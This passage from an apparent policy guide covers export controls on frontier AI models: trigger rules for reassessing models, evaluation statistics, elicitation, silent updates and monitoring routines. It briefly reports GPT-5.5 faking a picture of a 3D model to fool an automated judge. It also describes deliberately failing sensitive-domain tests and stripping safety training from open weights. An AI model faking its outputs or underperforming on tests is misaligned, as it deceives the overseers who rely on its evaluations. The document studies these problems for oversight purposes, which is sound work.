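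The new entries are not yet law, although some coverage suggests they are, such as the headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, and the 2025 catalogue applies until they adopt a new one. However, some transfers have required advance registration since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), a social media account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. This suggests that a developer may have to register before a first open release, even though the draft exempts models that are already public.

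These rules also affect foreign companies with laboratories in China. If a team in Shenzhen fine-tunes a model and sends the weights to its parent company in Munich, the transfer is an export from China. Since 1 July 2026, Chinese rules on outbound investment have extended the technology controls to transfers made as part of an investment, according to Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*. Moving a research team's technology into a new subsidiary in Singapore could therefore need the same check as selling it.

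### Dependence on foreign models

For many organizations outside the United States and China, losing a model they use is a bigger risk than needing a licence to export one. *Sovereign by necessity*, by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey, draws this lesson from the June shutdown. It argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the developer's home country can withdraw that access within days. The paper sees the danger as mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins.

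The shutdown is imperfect evidence for the article's argument, since American customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when everyone else did. The partial reopening supports it better, because US institutions regained Mythos 5 while foreign partners waited. The legal authority for the order was also less certain than the article suggests, but that would not have helped a hospital in Leeds that had lost its security tool.

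Woodward and Rogoyski don't think most countries can solve the problem by building their own frontier models. The cost of training the leading models rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running them. They recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic computers, keep open-weight models in reserve, share capacity with neighbouring countries, and invest in skills and ordinary security.

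Open-weight models are a useful backup but not yet an equal replacement for closed ones. The article cites a July 2026 assessment by British and American government testers of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code in any of 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, while the best closed models succeeded in about 20. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.

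The researchers also warn that this reserve is more politically exposed than people assume. China's October proposal strengthens their point, because it may make future Chinese releases depend on Beijing's approval. A government can stop the next release much more easily than recall weights that a European company has already downloaded. If that company improves the weights and sends them to a customer abroad, it becomes an exporter and has to classify its own version.

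## Deciding whether a model has materially advanced

Some developers update their models every few weeks, and few could carry out a full dual-use assessment each time. They need a way to tell when a model has materially advanced, meaning that its capabilities have changed enough to require a new assessment. Neither the EAR nor the EU and UK export rules define that point, so exporters have to set their own.

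A material advance is a reason to repeat the dual-use assessment, but it doesn't mean the model's legal status has changed. An unnecessary assessment takes some staff time, while a missed one can lead to an unlicensed export. The threshold for reassessing should therefore be well below the point where the developer expects a different result.

### Five possible tests

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
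|---|---|---|---|
| New version name | Releases the developer itself treats as new | Unannounced updates, new tools | Call a large upgrade a minor one |
| Added training compute | Long training runs, before they finish | Small runs on well-chosen data | Split the training into runs that each stay under the limit |
| General capability score | Broad progress, including from better methods | A jump in one dangerous skill | Train on material that resembles the test |
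| Test in a sensitive domain | Abilities that control lists describe | Domains nobody tested | Test with weak prompts or few attempts |
| Change in tools or safeguards | New abilities with unchanged weights | New training behind an unchanged product | Present the change as a routine product feature |

Comparing **version names** is the easiest test, and outsiders can use it too, but a name is partly a marketing decision. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 more than doubled Fable 5's score on agentic scientific research, although it looked like a small update when Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026 at the same price as Fable 5. Names can also suggest a difference in ability where none exists. Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards.

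**Training compute** has the weaknesses that ECCN 4E091 exposed, but a developer can know it before training starts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) recommends treating it as a floor. A large increase in compute is enough to put a model in a stricter category, but a model can still belong in one after a small increase.

General scores combine many tests, which hides narrow gains. If an index averages 20 tests, a 40-point gain on the hacking test raises the index by only two points. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers also sometimes train a model for a particular benchmark. The model's score then rises faster than its ability. Gupta and Reddie describe the same problem in regulation, where companies learn to satisfy a measure in ways that make it a worse indicator of the danger.

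**Sensitive-domain tests** are the most relevant to export controls because they can measure a listed function directly. They are also expensive and often small, and a developer can easily make a model fail them on purpose.

**Tools and safeguards** can suddenly change a model's risk without any further training, as the June 2026 order on Fable 5 showed. Toh and Jain's five-level autonomy scale is a convenient way to notice changes in tools. A model at the lowest level only answers prompts, one in the middle carries out plans with human checkpoints, and one at the highest level can acquire resources or start other agents. A developer that moves a model up a level has a reason to reassess it even if its test scores stay the same.

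### Two measures of the same release

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November 2026, shows how much the choice of measure matters. On 11 November, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* that the model scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found that the best score was rising by 14 points a year, so the five-point lead looks like an ordinary new release, worth about four months of progress.

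The Remote Labor Index gives a very different impression. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, and a model gets credit only if its work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, nearly double the roughly 21 per cent for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5.

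Both results can be right, because a freelance project takes many steps and one bad step can ruin it. If a project has ten steps and a model gets each right 85.5 per cent of the time, it finishes about 21 per cent of projects. At 91.5 per cent per step, it finishes about 41 per cent. A modest general improvement can therefore produce a large increase in finished work. Breaking into a network also takes many steps, so a small rise in a general score is weak evidence that a model's hacking ability has barely changed.

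Other measures of the same release point in different directions:

- Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 by more than ten per cent on most of 14 benchmarks, reports Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*.
- Some scores barely moved compared with Opus 5.5, and the older model kept a lead on a few tests where a judge rates the finished work, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.
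- The evaluation group METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", relying mainly on one model-training task and on information from Anthropic.
- Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, writes Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

In the October round of the same project, the best models met an average of 65 per cent of the criteria for each task, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. A test that records only whether the work is acceptable would show no progress until a model passed. A developer should also keep the partial scores, since they can give some warning before that happens.

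The comparison model matters as much as the test. Fable 5.2 leads the previous record holder, a competitor's model, by five points. Epoch AI's September figures put Fable 5 at about 162.5. If the scale hasn't shifted since, Anthropic's own models gained 11.5 points in five months, which would have taken about ten months at the recent rate. A company that compares each release only with the one before may not notice that several small updates add up to a large one. It should compare each version with the last one it fully assessed.

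### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks and its successor solves 50. The ten-point rise may be real, or the new model may have been lucky. A standard check divides the rise by its expected random error:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' success rates and n is the number of tasks each model attempted. With 100 tasks the error is √(0.0024 + 0.0025) = 0.07, so z = 0.10 / 0.07 ≈ 1.4. If the models were equally able, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. With 400 tasks the error halves to 0.035 and z rises to about 2.9, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than one per cent of the time. Researchers usually want z to be at least 1.96, which corresponds to the five per cent significance level.

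A z of 1.4 doesn't show that the model stayed the same. The 95 per cent range for the change runs from a fall of about four points to a rise of about 24, so the test can't rule out a very large gain. The developer should run more tasks instead of recording "no significant change" and stopping there. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point rise from 40 per cent requires nearly 400 tasks per model.

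The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, but developers usually give both models the same tasks. They can then count only the tasks where the results differ. If the new model solved 15 tasks that the old one failed and failed five that the old one solved, the net gain is still ten, but z is 10 / √20 ≈ 2.2, so the same 100 tasks are now enough. This only works if the developer kept the old model's result on every task, not just its total.

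Related tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose the 400 tasks consist of ten flaws in each of 40 programs, and a model that can handle one flaw in a program can usually handle the others. If results on tasks from the same program have a correlation of 0.3, the 400 tasks provide about as much information as 108 independent tasks, and z drops from 2.9 to about 1.5.

Running many tests also creates false alarms. If a developer checks 14 independent benchmarks at the 5 per cent significance level and nothing has changed, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference. The developer should choose the tests that matter for export controls before seeing any results.

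Fable 5.2's result on the Remote Labor Index passes this check easily, since a rise from 21 to 41.3 per cent on 240 projects gives z ≈ 5. The five-point lead on Epoch AI's index is less certain. The index's 90 per cent range for Fable 5 extended about three points either side of its score. If the ranges for the two newer models are as wide and their errors are independent, z is about 1.8.

Government tests of hacking ability often have few tasks. In the British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 solved none of the 41 browser tasks, while the best closed models solved about 20. That gap is far too large to be luck, but a model with a true success rate of seven per cent would fail all 41 tasks about one time in 20, so the result doesn't prove that Kimi K3 can't solve such tasks at all.

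The gap on the simulated network attack, one success in ten attempts compared with six or seven, is less certain. If two models were equally able, luck would produce a gap as large as one against six about six per cent of the time. The network result alone would be fairly weak evidence, but the evaluation is convincing because both tests show a difference in the same direction. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a ten per cent chance of success, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

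When results are missing, it also helps to check whether they could change the ranking. The June 2026 order interrupted the Remote Labor Index's test of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's Chinese-language report *AI打工大排行* (2026). The model's success rate was then 16.1 per cent. Failing all 22 remaining projects would have lowered it to 14.6 per cent, and passing them all would have raised it to about 24 per cent. Even the lowest figure was well above the next model's 8.3 per cent, so the missing results didn't affect the ranking.

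### Why weak testing understates capability

A success shows that a model can do a task, but a model may fail at a task it can do because it ran out of time, lacked a tool it needed, misunderstood the instructions or refused. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model's best performance. Someone who later obtains the weights can spend months on elicitation, so a developer that tests carelessly will underestimate what it is exporting.

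In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each model had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful chip when the task needed one. A second agent criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. The testers found this especially useful because the working agents overrated their own output. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

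The best earlier published score was 4.17 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 in a different setup. In the final results, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent. Some of that rise probably came from better tools and more money, but these arrived together with the new models, so it is hard to separate their effects.

A developer can separate the effect of a new model from that of a new setup by running the old model in the new setup. Suppose the old model scored 20 per cent in the old setup and scores 32 per cent in the new one, while the new model scores 45 per cent. The setup accounts for 12 points of the 25-point rise and the new model for 13. This comparison can also show that the old model needs a new assessment, since customers who already have its weights can use the better setup.

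A model can score lower at a higher effort setting. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on the coding test FrontierCode at its second-highest effort setting and 45.7 per cent at its highest, which cost three times as much per task (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2*). A developer should therefore test a model at several settings and use the best result.

Safeguards can distort the results even more. When Fable 5.1 refuses a request about hacking or biology, an older model can answer in its place. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that older models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on the SRE Bench test. Counting those tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score from 22.9 per cent to 10.7 per cent. Neither figure measures what the weights could do with the safeguards off. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes the same problem with Fable 5, which ranked at or near the top when an older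 model answered the refused prompts, but much lower when testers scored refusals as failures.

Which version to test depends on what the developer will export. For hosted access, the developer should assess the whole product with its safeguards, plus whatever an attacker could get by defeating them. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a score for that kind of product, because Artificial Analysis ran its tests with the fallback models switched on. For a transfer of weights, the developer should test without safeguards, because the recipient may be able to remove them. Toh and Jain cite research in which people removed the safety training from an open-weight model for less than $200 of computing.

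Scoring can also inflate the result. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, where its scores closely matched those of human judges. On newer models its scores were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9 per cent, while human judges gave it 6.25 per cent. In one project GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and a judge could catch this only by opening the model file. The automated judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so a developer could use it for frequent checks and save human judges for results near a trigger.

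### How existing rules define a significant change

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative test for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The test is met if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

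For a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, the EU threshold of one third is 3.3 × 10^25. Fine-tuning a 500-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of exploits takes 3 × 10^21 operations, about 0.003 per cent of the original training. The security company that turned a general model into a router-breaking tool would fall far below the threshold, although its version probably matches control list entry 4D004. The test suits its purpose, which is to avoid giving every small business that fine-tunes a model the full duties of a provider. It also applies only to outside companies. When the original developer trains its model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, so the developer can't use them to decide when to look for new dangers.

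Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once had a numerical trigger for deciding whether a model had advanced enough to need new tests. The first version, from 2023, required them after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods, and at least every three months. If a developer uses 1.5 times as much compute as before and each operation achieves three times as much, effective compute has risen 4.5 times. In October 2024 the company kept the fourfold figure but changed the time limit to six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, was similar, with a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress.

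These triggers covered better training methods, which raw compute doesn't measure, and the time limits covered small improvements that build up. But effective compute is an estimate. A developer has to judge how much compute the old methods would have needed for the same performance, and the answer depends on which tasks are used to measure performance, since a model can improve fourfold at chemistry and hardly at all at writing.

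In version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic moved to publishing risk reports every three to six months. If it releases a model between reports that it judges significantly more capable than those already covered, it discusses the effect on risk. This is more flexible than a fixed multiple and probably harder to circumvent by accident, but outsiders can't tell in advance what would count. Mowshowitz complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel. He agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's next biology threshold but wanted to know what higher number would have.

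OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is broader. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, minor updates with unexpectedly large gains, and significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights. It is the closest of these rules to what an exporter needs, because it includes changes that don't involve training. Its weakness is that someone has to test a minor update to find out whether the gain was unexpectedly large.

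### Absolute or added capability

People also disagree about whether to judge a model only by what it can do or by what it adds to the tools people already have. Researchers often call this added risk or capability marginal risk or uplift.

Export control law gives one reason to judge a model by its absolute capability. Entry 4D004 covers certain hacking tools whether or not a rival sells a better one, and an exporter can't ignore the entry just because everyone else's product does the same. Gupta and Reddie's definition of AI weaponization also supports this approach, since it includes an "objective immediate capability" to cause harm whatever the developer intended. Absolute capability is also easier to track, because a developer can test its own model but may not know what competitors' models can do with their safeguards off.

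Measuring only added capability could also let the danger grow without anyone reassessing it. Suppose developers reassess only when their model is ten points better than the best one available, and every two months a different company releases a model that beats the best by four points. After a year the best model is 24 points stronger, and nobody has done an assessment. Existing tools can also become unavailable, as Fable 5 did for its customers in June 2026.

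The best argument for assessing added capability is that controlling something doesn't protect anyone if people can easily get it elsewhere. BIS accepted this when it exempted closed models from 4E091 if they were below the level of the best open model, and section 4817 requires agencies to consider what foreign countries already have. Anthropic relied on the same reasoning in June, when it showed that weaker models could write the demonstration code in the Amazon report. Without such a comparison, a developer could spend weeks assessing an ability that people can already get from any search engine.

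Added capability can also be more informative than test scores. Once a model scores nearly 100 per cent on a test, the test can't measure further gains, but the time the model saves may keep growing. In an exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 system card, expert teams used the model on a difficult biology problem. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, none of the reports scored above three out of ten for feasibility, so the model mostly saved time on plans that might not work. The graders' estimates also weren't based on measurements of teams working without the model.

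A fixed baseline shows a model's progress even when competing models improve at the same rate. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI measured how much its models help with biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. A competitor's launch can't change that comparison, but the baseline resembles the tools people actually have less each year.

For export controls, absolute capability is a better trigger for a new assessment than added capability. The assessment mainly involves checking the model against list entries and likely uses, which depend on what the model does. Added capability is better considered during the assessment, where it can help show which risks deserve the most attention and support a company's argument that a licence requirement would achieve little. A developer that uses added capability as the trigger assumes that the government will agree about what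 is already available, but the government disagreed in June 2026.

### A written trigger rule

No single test is good enough, so a developer should combine several and reassess the model if it meets any of them. Toh and Jain's system similarly assigns a model the highest category it reaches on any measure. Averaging the measures would let a low compute figure offset a large jump in hacking ability.

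A reasonable rule would require a new dual-use assessment if any of the following has happened since the last full one:

1. The developer has trained the model, in a run of any size, to improve an ability that a control list entry describes.
2. Further training has added ten per cent or more to the model's training compute.
3. The model has gained at least four months' worth of recent frontier progress on a general index, currently about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
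4. In a sensitive domain, its success rate has risen by ten percentage points or more, or it has completed a kind of task that no earlier version could.
5. It has gained a tool or permission that lets it act on outside systems, the developer has weakened a safeguard, or someone has credibly reported a way past one.
6. Six months have passed.

Someone should check the items on the list before releasing a new named version or any unnamed update to the weights. A new version name isn't itself one of those items.

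The exact figures are judgement calls, and a company that makes security tools should probably use lower ones. A five-point difference on the general index could arise by chance, so the third item will cause some unnecessary assessments. That is acceptable because an unnecessary assessment is much less serious than a missed change. For the fourth item, if the result is too uncertain to rule out a ten-point rise, the developer should run more tasks or, if it has none left, treat the item as met.

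Fable 5.2 would have met the third item if Anthropic had last assessed Fable 5. The company fine-tuning a model to break into routers would meet the first item on the day it started training. The Amazon report would have met the fifth as soon as Anthropic learned of it. But the shutdown came about 90 minutes after the government's letter, so a new assessment could have helped only if Anthropic had known about the report earlier. Another 400 billion tokens of general text would add only 1.2 per cent to the compute of the 500-billion-parameter model and wouldn't require an assessment unless the test results changed.

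The rule is easy to undermine if the people who apply it also want to release the model. The developer should choose the tests, settings and thresholds before training ends, keep some tasks secret from the training team, and give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the release date. That person should write down their reasons when they decide not to reassess. A company that has promised a government early access to materially more capable models, as Anthropic has, will need to explain why it thought a model didn't qualify.

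## What to monitor between assessments

A trigger rule only works if someone notices the trigger. That is easy for a planned release, which usually goes through an approval process. Other changes don't go through that process: an engineer lets a model run for longer, a provider updates the model behind a hosted service, an outside researcher gets past a safeguard, or BIS publishes a rule.

### A monitoring routine

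This routine would suit the developer of a general-purpose frontier model. A company that only uses someone else's model mainly needs the rows on silent updates and the law.

| Stream | Signal | Source | How often | Who looks | Start a new assessment if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training | Training records | Every run | Training lead | It targets a listed ability, or total added compute reaches 10% |
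| Model | New tool, permission or longer run time | Product change log | Every change | Product engineer | The model can now act on outside systems, or does much better on sensitive tests |
| Model | Silent update by a provider | Changelog, version name, automated checks | Daily | Customer's engineer | New tests confirm a stronger sensitive ability |
| Safeguards | Reported bypass, weakened filter | Outside researchers, misuse logs, other developers | Continuously | Safety engineer on call | The report is credible, or the filter is weaker |
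| Outside world | Independent test of the model | Government testers, research groups | Weekly | Evaluation lead | Outsiders get clearly better results than the last assessment assumed |
| Outside world | Comparable open-weight model | Release announcements | Monthly | Evaluation lead | Rarely on its own; record it for the next assessment |
| Law | List entry, rule, letter to another company, court ruling | Federal Register, BIS emails, law firms | Every working day | Export control lawyer | It could cover the model, its users or their kind of access |

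The law needs to be checked daily because BIS can act quickly. Its rule on data centres and advanced chips took effect four days after BIS announced it on 15 November 2026, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Other changes have dates known in advance. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule covering affiliates of certain listed organizations is suspended until 10 January 2027. If the suspension lapses, an exporter may need a licence for a customer that isn't itself on any list.

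Companies have to learn of other companies' "is informed" letters from the press or the recipient. A letter binds only the company that receives it, but it gives competitors good reason to check whether their own models have the same ability or the same weakness in their safeguards.

Longer run times are easy to overlook because the model's weights stay the same. Claude Mythos Preview's work on HAWK took about 60 hours, and a test with a two-hour limit could have missed that ability. A developer that raises the run-time limit for users should rerun its sensitive tests at the new limit.

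### What each company can see

A **developer** has its own training records, filters and misuse logs, but someone still has to compare the deployed system with those records. On three occasions in 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok got a version with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

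A **company fine-tuning an open-weight model** holds its own copy, which the original developer can't change. It can record the file's hash, a short code that changes if the file does, to show later which version it assessed. It knows how it fine-tuned the model but may know little about the original training, so it should also follow independent tests and bypass reports for the original model. A company that fine-tunes through a hosted service has less control. OpenAI, for example, shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base models.

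A **customer** of a hosted model sees only the model's name, its answers and what the provider publishes. The customer seldom has to classify the model, since it has no weights to export, but it may have to reassess products it has built on the model or technical information it sends abroad. After the June 2026 order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to trace every internal tool that could reach the two models, including through fallback settings, and to find out which foreign nationals could use those tools. The law firm also recommended recording when access stopped and which model replaced the suspended one. It was especially concerned about software that automatically switches to the latest model.

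### Silent updates

A silent update is a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects its behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models over the internet. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in the published safety tests. Eight kept public changelogs, but only two of the nine flagged changes relevant to safety. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months.

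Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a model ID never change, but that the safety classifiers and the system that routes requests can. A customer can therefore use the same ID for a year while the safeguards around the model become stricter or looser.

Customers can detect some silent updates cheaply. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to each candidate, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour and recorded these values for the first token of the reply. They compared the averages from one set of 24 readings with those from the next:

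S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of candidate tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. If there are two candidates and their averages move from −0.2 and −1.8 to −1.0 and −0.5, S is (0.8 + 1.3) / 2 = 1.05. The researchers reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service.

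The researchers found 37 suspected changes over more than four months. That is about one every 14 months for each hosted model, although the rate varied a lot between providers. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of them, and the 19 OpenAI services showed none. The researchers had no independent record of what had changed. Two of the providers they contacted replied, but neither would give details.

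In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year. It was much worse at detecting LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that makes smaller changes to a model. It also works only on services that report log probabilities. Of the services reachable through the gateway OpenRouter, 23 per cent reported them.

New chips or a revised system prompt can also set off an alarm, so an alarm doesn't show that a model has become more capable. *AgentProv* (2026) found that changes to system prompts made text-based checks wrongly flag honest providers for substituting a model. Its own method instead compares which tools a model chooses, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. Ordinary changes in settings tend to shift all of a model's answers together, so *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to reduce false alarms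 by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give.

A customer should therefore respond to an alarm by rerunning a small set of sensitive tests and asking the provider what changed. It should check its contract before running the tests, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that ban benchmarking or could be read as banning it.

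### Fixing a version and asking for notice

The simplest protection is to request a specific model version by its full name instead of an alias that moves to newer versions. This matters most for specialised models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* listed "daybreak-red-latest" and "daybreak-blue-latest", names for models that approved defenders use in security work. If a company builds a product on a name ending in "latest", the product could become better at hacking without any change to the company's own software.

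On Azure, customers with standard deployments can move to each new default model version automatically, move only when the current version expires, or opt out of automatic upgrades. Opting out is safest for export control because a person has to approve each change, but the application stops working if nobody upgrades it before the old version retires. Microsoft upgrades preview models regardless of the customer's setting, so they are a poor choice for a product that needs a stable assessment.

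Providers differ in how much notice they give:

- OpenAI promises at least six months before retiring a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten all of these periods.
- Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Amazon Bedrock and one of the Google Cloud services set their own dates.
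- Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version of an OpenAI model becomes the default on Azure.

Two weeks' notice is too short if a company needs a month to repeat its assessment. A customer with enough bargaining power should ask for 60 days' notice of new weights or a model's retirement, and 30 days' notice of new tools, weaker safeguards or changes in routing. For urgent fixes and government letters, it should ask for notice within one working day. The contract should also allow the customer to test the model for compliance purposes.

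Anthropic had so little warning in June 2026 that a notice clause would not have kept Fable 5 running, so a customer also needs a fallback model that it has already assessed. Microsoft recommends an inventory that lists each application's model version, upgrade setting, fallback and owner. A lawyer could also use it to see which products a new letter affects.

### Testing by governments

Governments now run some of the most important independent tests. *Policy Pulse* (2026) called the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos the first government assessment of a frontier model's offensive cyber ability. The institute then tested GPT-5.5. In the United States, CAISI also tests models. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models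 in selected areas.

Under the June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability and are therefore "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily, and the order doesn't authorise a mandatory licensing system for releasing models. A developer whose model is designated should reassess it, because the government has found a serious cyber capability, although the designation isn't an export classification.

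Outsiders can learn little from this process. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) that the NSA's deputy director wouldn't say which companies were participating. A customer therefore can't assume that the NSA has tested a model, or that a model without a public designation fell below the threshold.

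### Reporting new capabilities to a coordinator

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, June 2024) proposed a national system for reporting dangerous new AI abilities. Developers and independent researchers would send their findings to a government coordinator, who would pass the important ones to agencies able to respond. If a model learned to attack industrial equipment, for example, those agencies could warn operators before the finding became public. The proposal adapts a practice from cybersecurity, where researchers report a software flaw privately so that others can fix it before it becomes public.

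A version from the Federation of American Scientists would put the coordinator inside BIS. That would get evidence quickly to the people who write export controls, but it might discourage reporting, because the same agency could respond to a report by requiring a licence. O'Brien and colleagues already considered fear of the consequences a major reason companies and researchers might not report.

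The United States hasn't adopted the full proposal. In September 2024, BIS (2024) proposed mandatory reporting for developers of powerful dual-use models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that proposal in January 2025, and the tracking site frtracker.app still listed the rule as proposed in February 2026. The June 2026 order created a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, but the clearinghouse doesn't collect reports about what AI models can do.

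Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in March 2025 to share information about bypasses, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In May 2026 the forum, which these companies belong to, was still exploring how to share such information with governments. An article in War on the Rocks reports that government and industry have no established channel for sharing information about biological risks.

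A developer has to decide in advance whom to contact about a new capability. It should also consult its export control lawyer before sending technical details to another company, because sharing them with that company's foreign staff could itself be an export.

### How monitoring fails

**Too many alerts** can make people stop reading them. Suppose a company runs 40 automated checks a day, each with a one per cent chance of a false alarm. It will get about 146 false alarms a year. If it investigates only when the same check fails again the next day on new data, and the errors are independent, the number falls to between one and two. Waiting for the second failure delays the investigation by a day, which is acceptable for a small shift in a model's answers but not for a credible bypass report.

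Abraham and Bucknall suggest another way to limit the work. They would require a full evaluation only for a large change in capability, updated documentation for a gradual shift in behaviour, and a logged disclosure for a changed component, such as a filter. Their proposal concerns public disclosure, but a company could sort its internal alerts the same way. It would need an exception for weakened safeguards, which can be urgent even when the model's abilities stay the same.

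Sometimes nobody has the authority to act on a report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that being able to receive reports doesn't make a company able to respond to them. A company should name one person, and a deputy, who can start an assessment and stop transfers without waiting for a meeting. They need to be reachable at all hours, as the timing of the June letter showed.

**Evaluation staff may not know the law.** When a model recovers a cryptographic key, an engineer might record one more solved task, while an export control lawyer would recognise a function described in the control list. The lawyer can label each sensitive test with the nearest entry, such as 4D004 for exploit-writing or 5D002 for code-breaking, so that engineers can tell which results to send on without having to interpret the entry.

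Lawyers who receive only a product description may classify the model as it was a year ago, not as it is now. Every month, they should get the test scores, the tools and time limits used, and any bypass reports. They should also get a message the same day a result meets the trigger rule. The evaluation lead needs to hear about legal changes too, because only someone who knows the model can tell whether a new control list entry describes it.

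A company can find many of these problems with a drill. It might send a made-up bypass report to the on-call safety engineer late on a Friday and record how long the report takes to reach someone who can stop a transfer.

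## Re-running the dual-use assessment, with a worked example

Once a signal meets the trigger rule, the organization must reassess which of its transfers need a licence. The EAR let exporters choose the method, so the order below is only a suggestion, but exporters must keep records by law.

| Step | Evidence that suffices | Who decides | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze and describe the version | Hashes of the weights, tools, filters and system prompt | Engineering lead | A locked copy and a one-page description |
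| 2. List what leaves, and to whom | Contracts, server locations, staff access lists | Export control officer | The list of transfers |
| 3. Record what changed | Training plan and change log since the last full assessment | Training lead | The original documents, unedited |
| 4. Test the sensitive domains | Results with and without safeguards, with the old version in the same setup | Evaluation lead | Every task result, setting and log |
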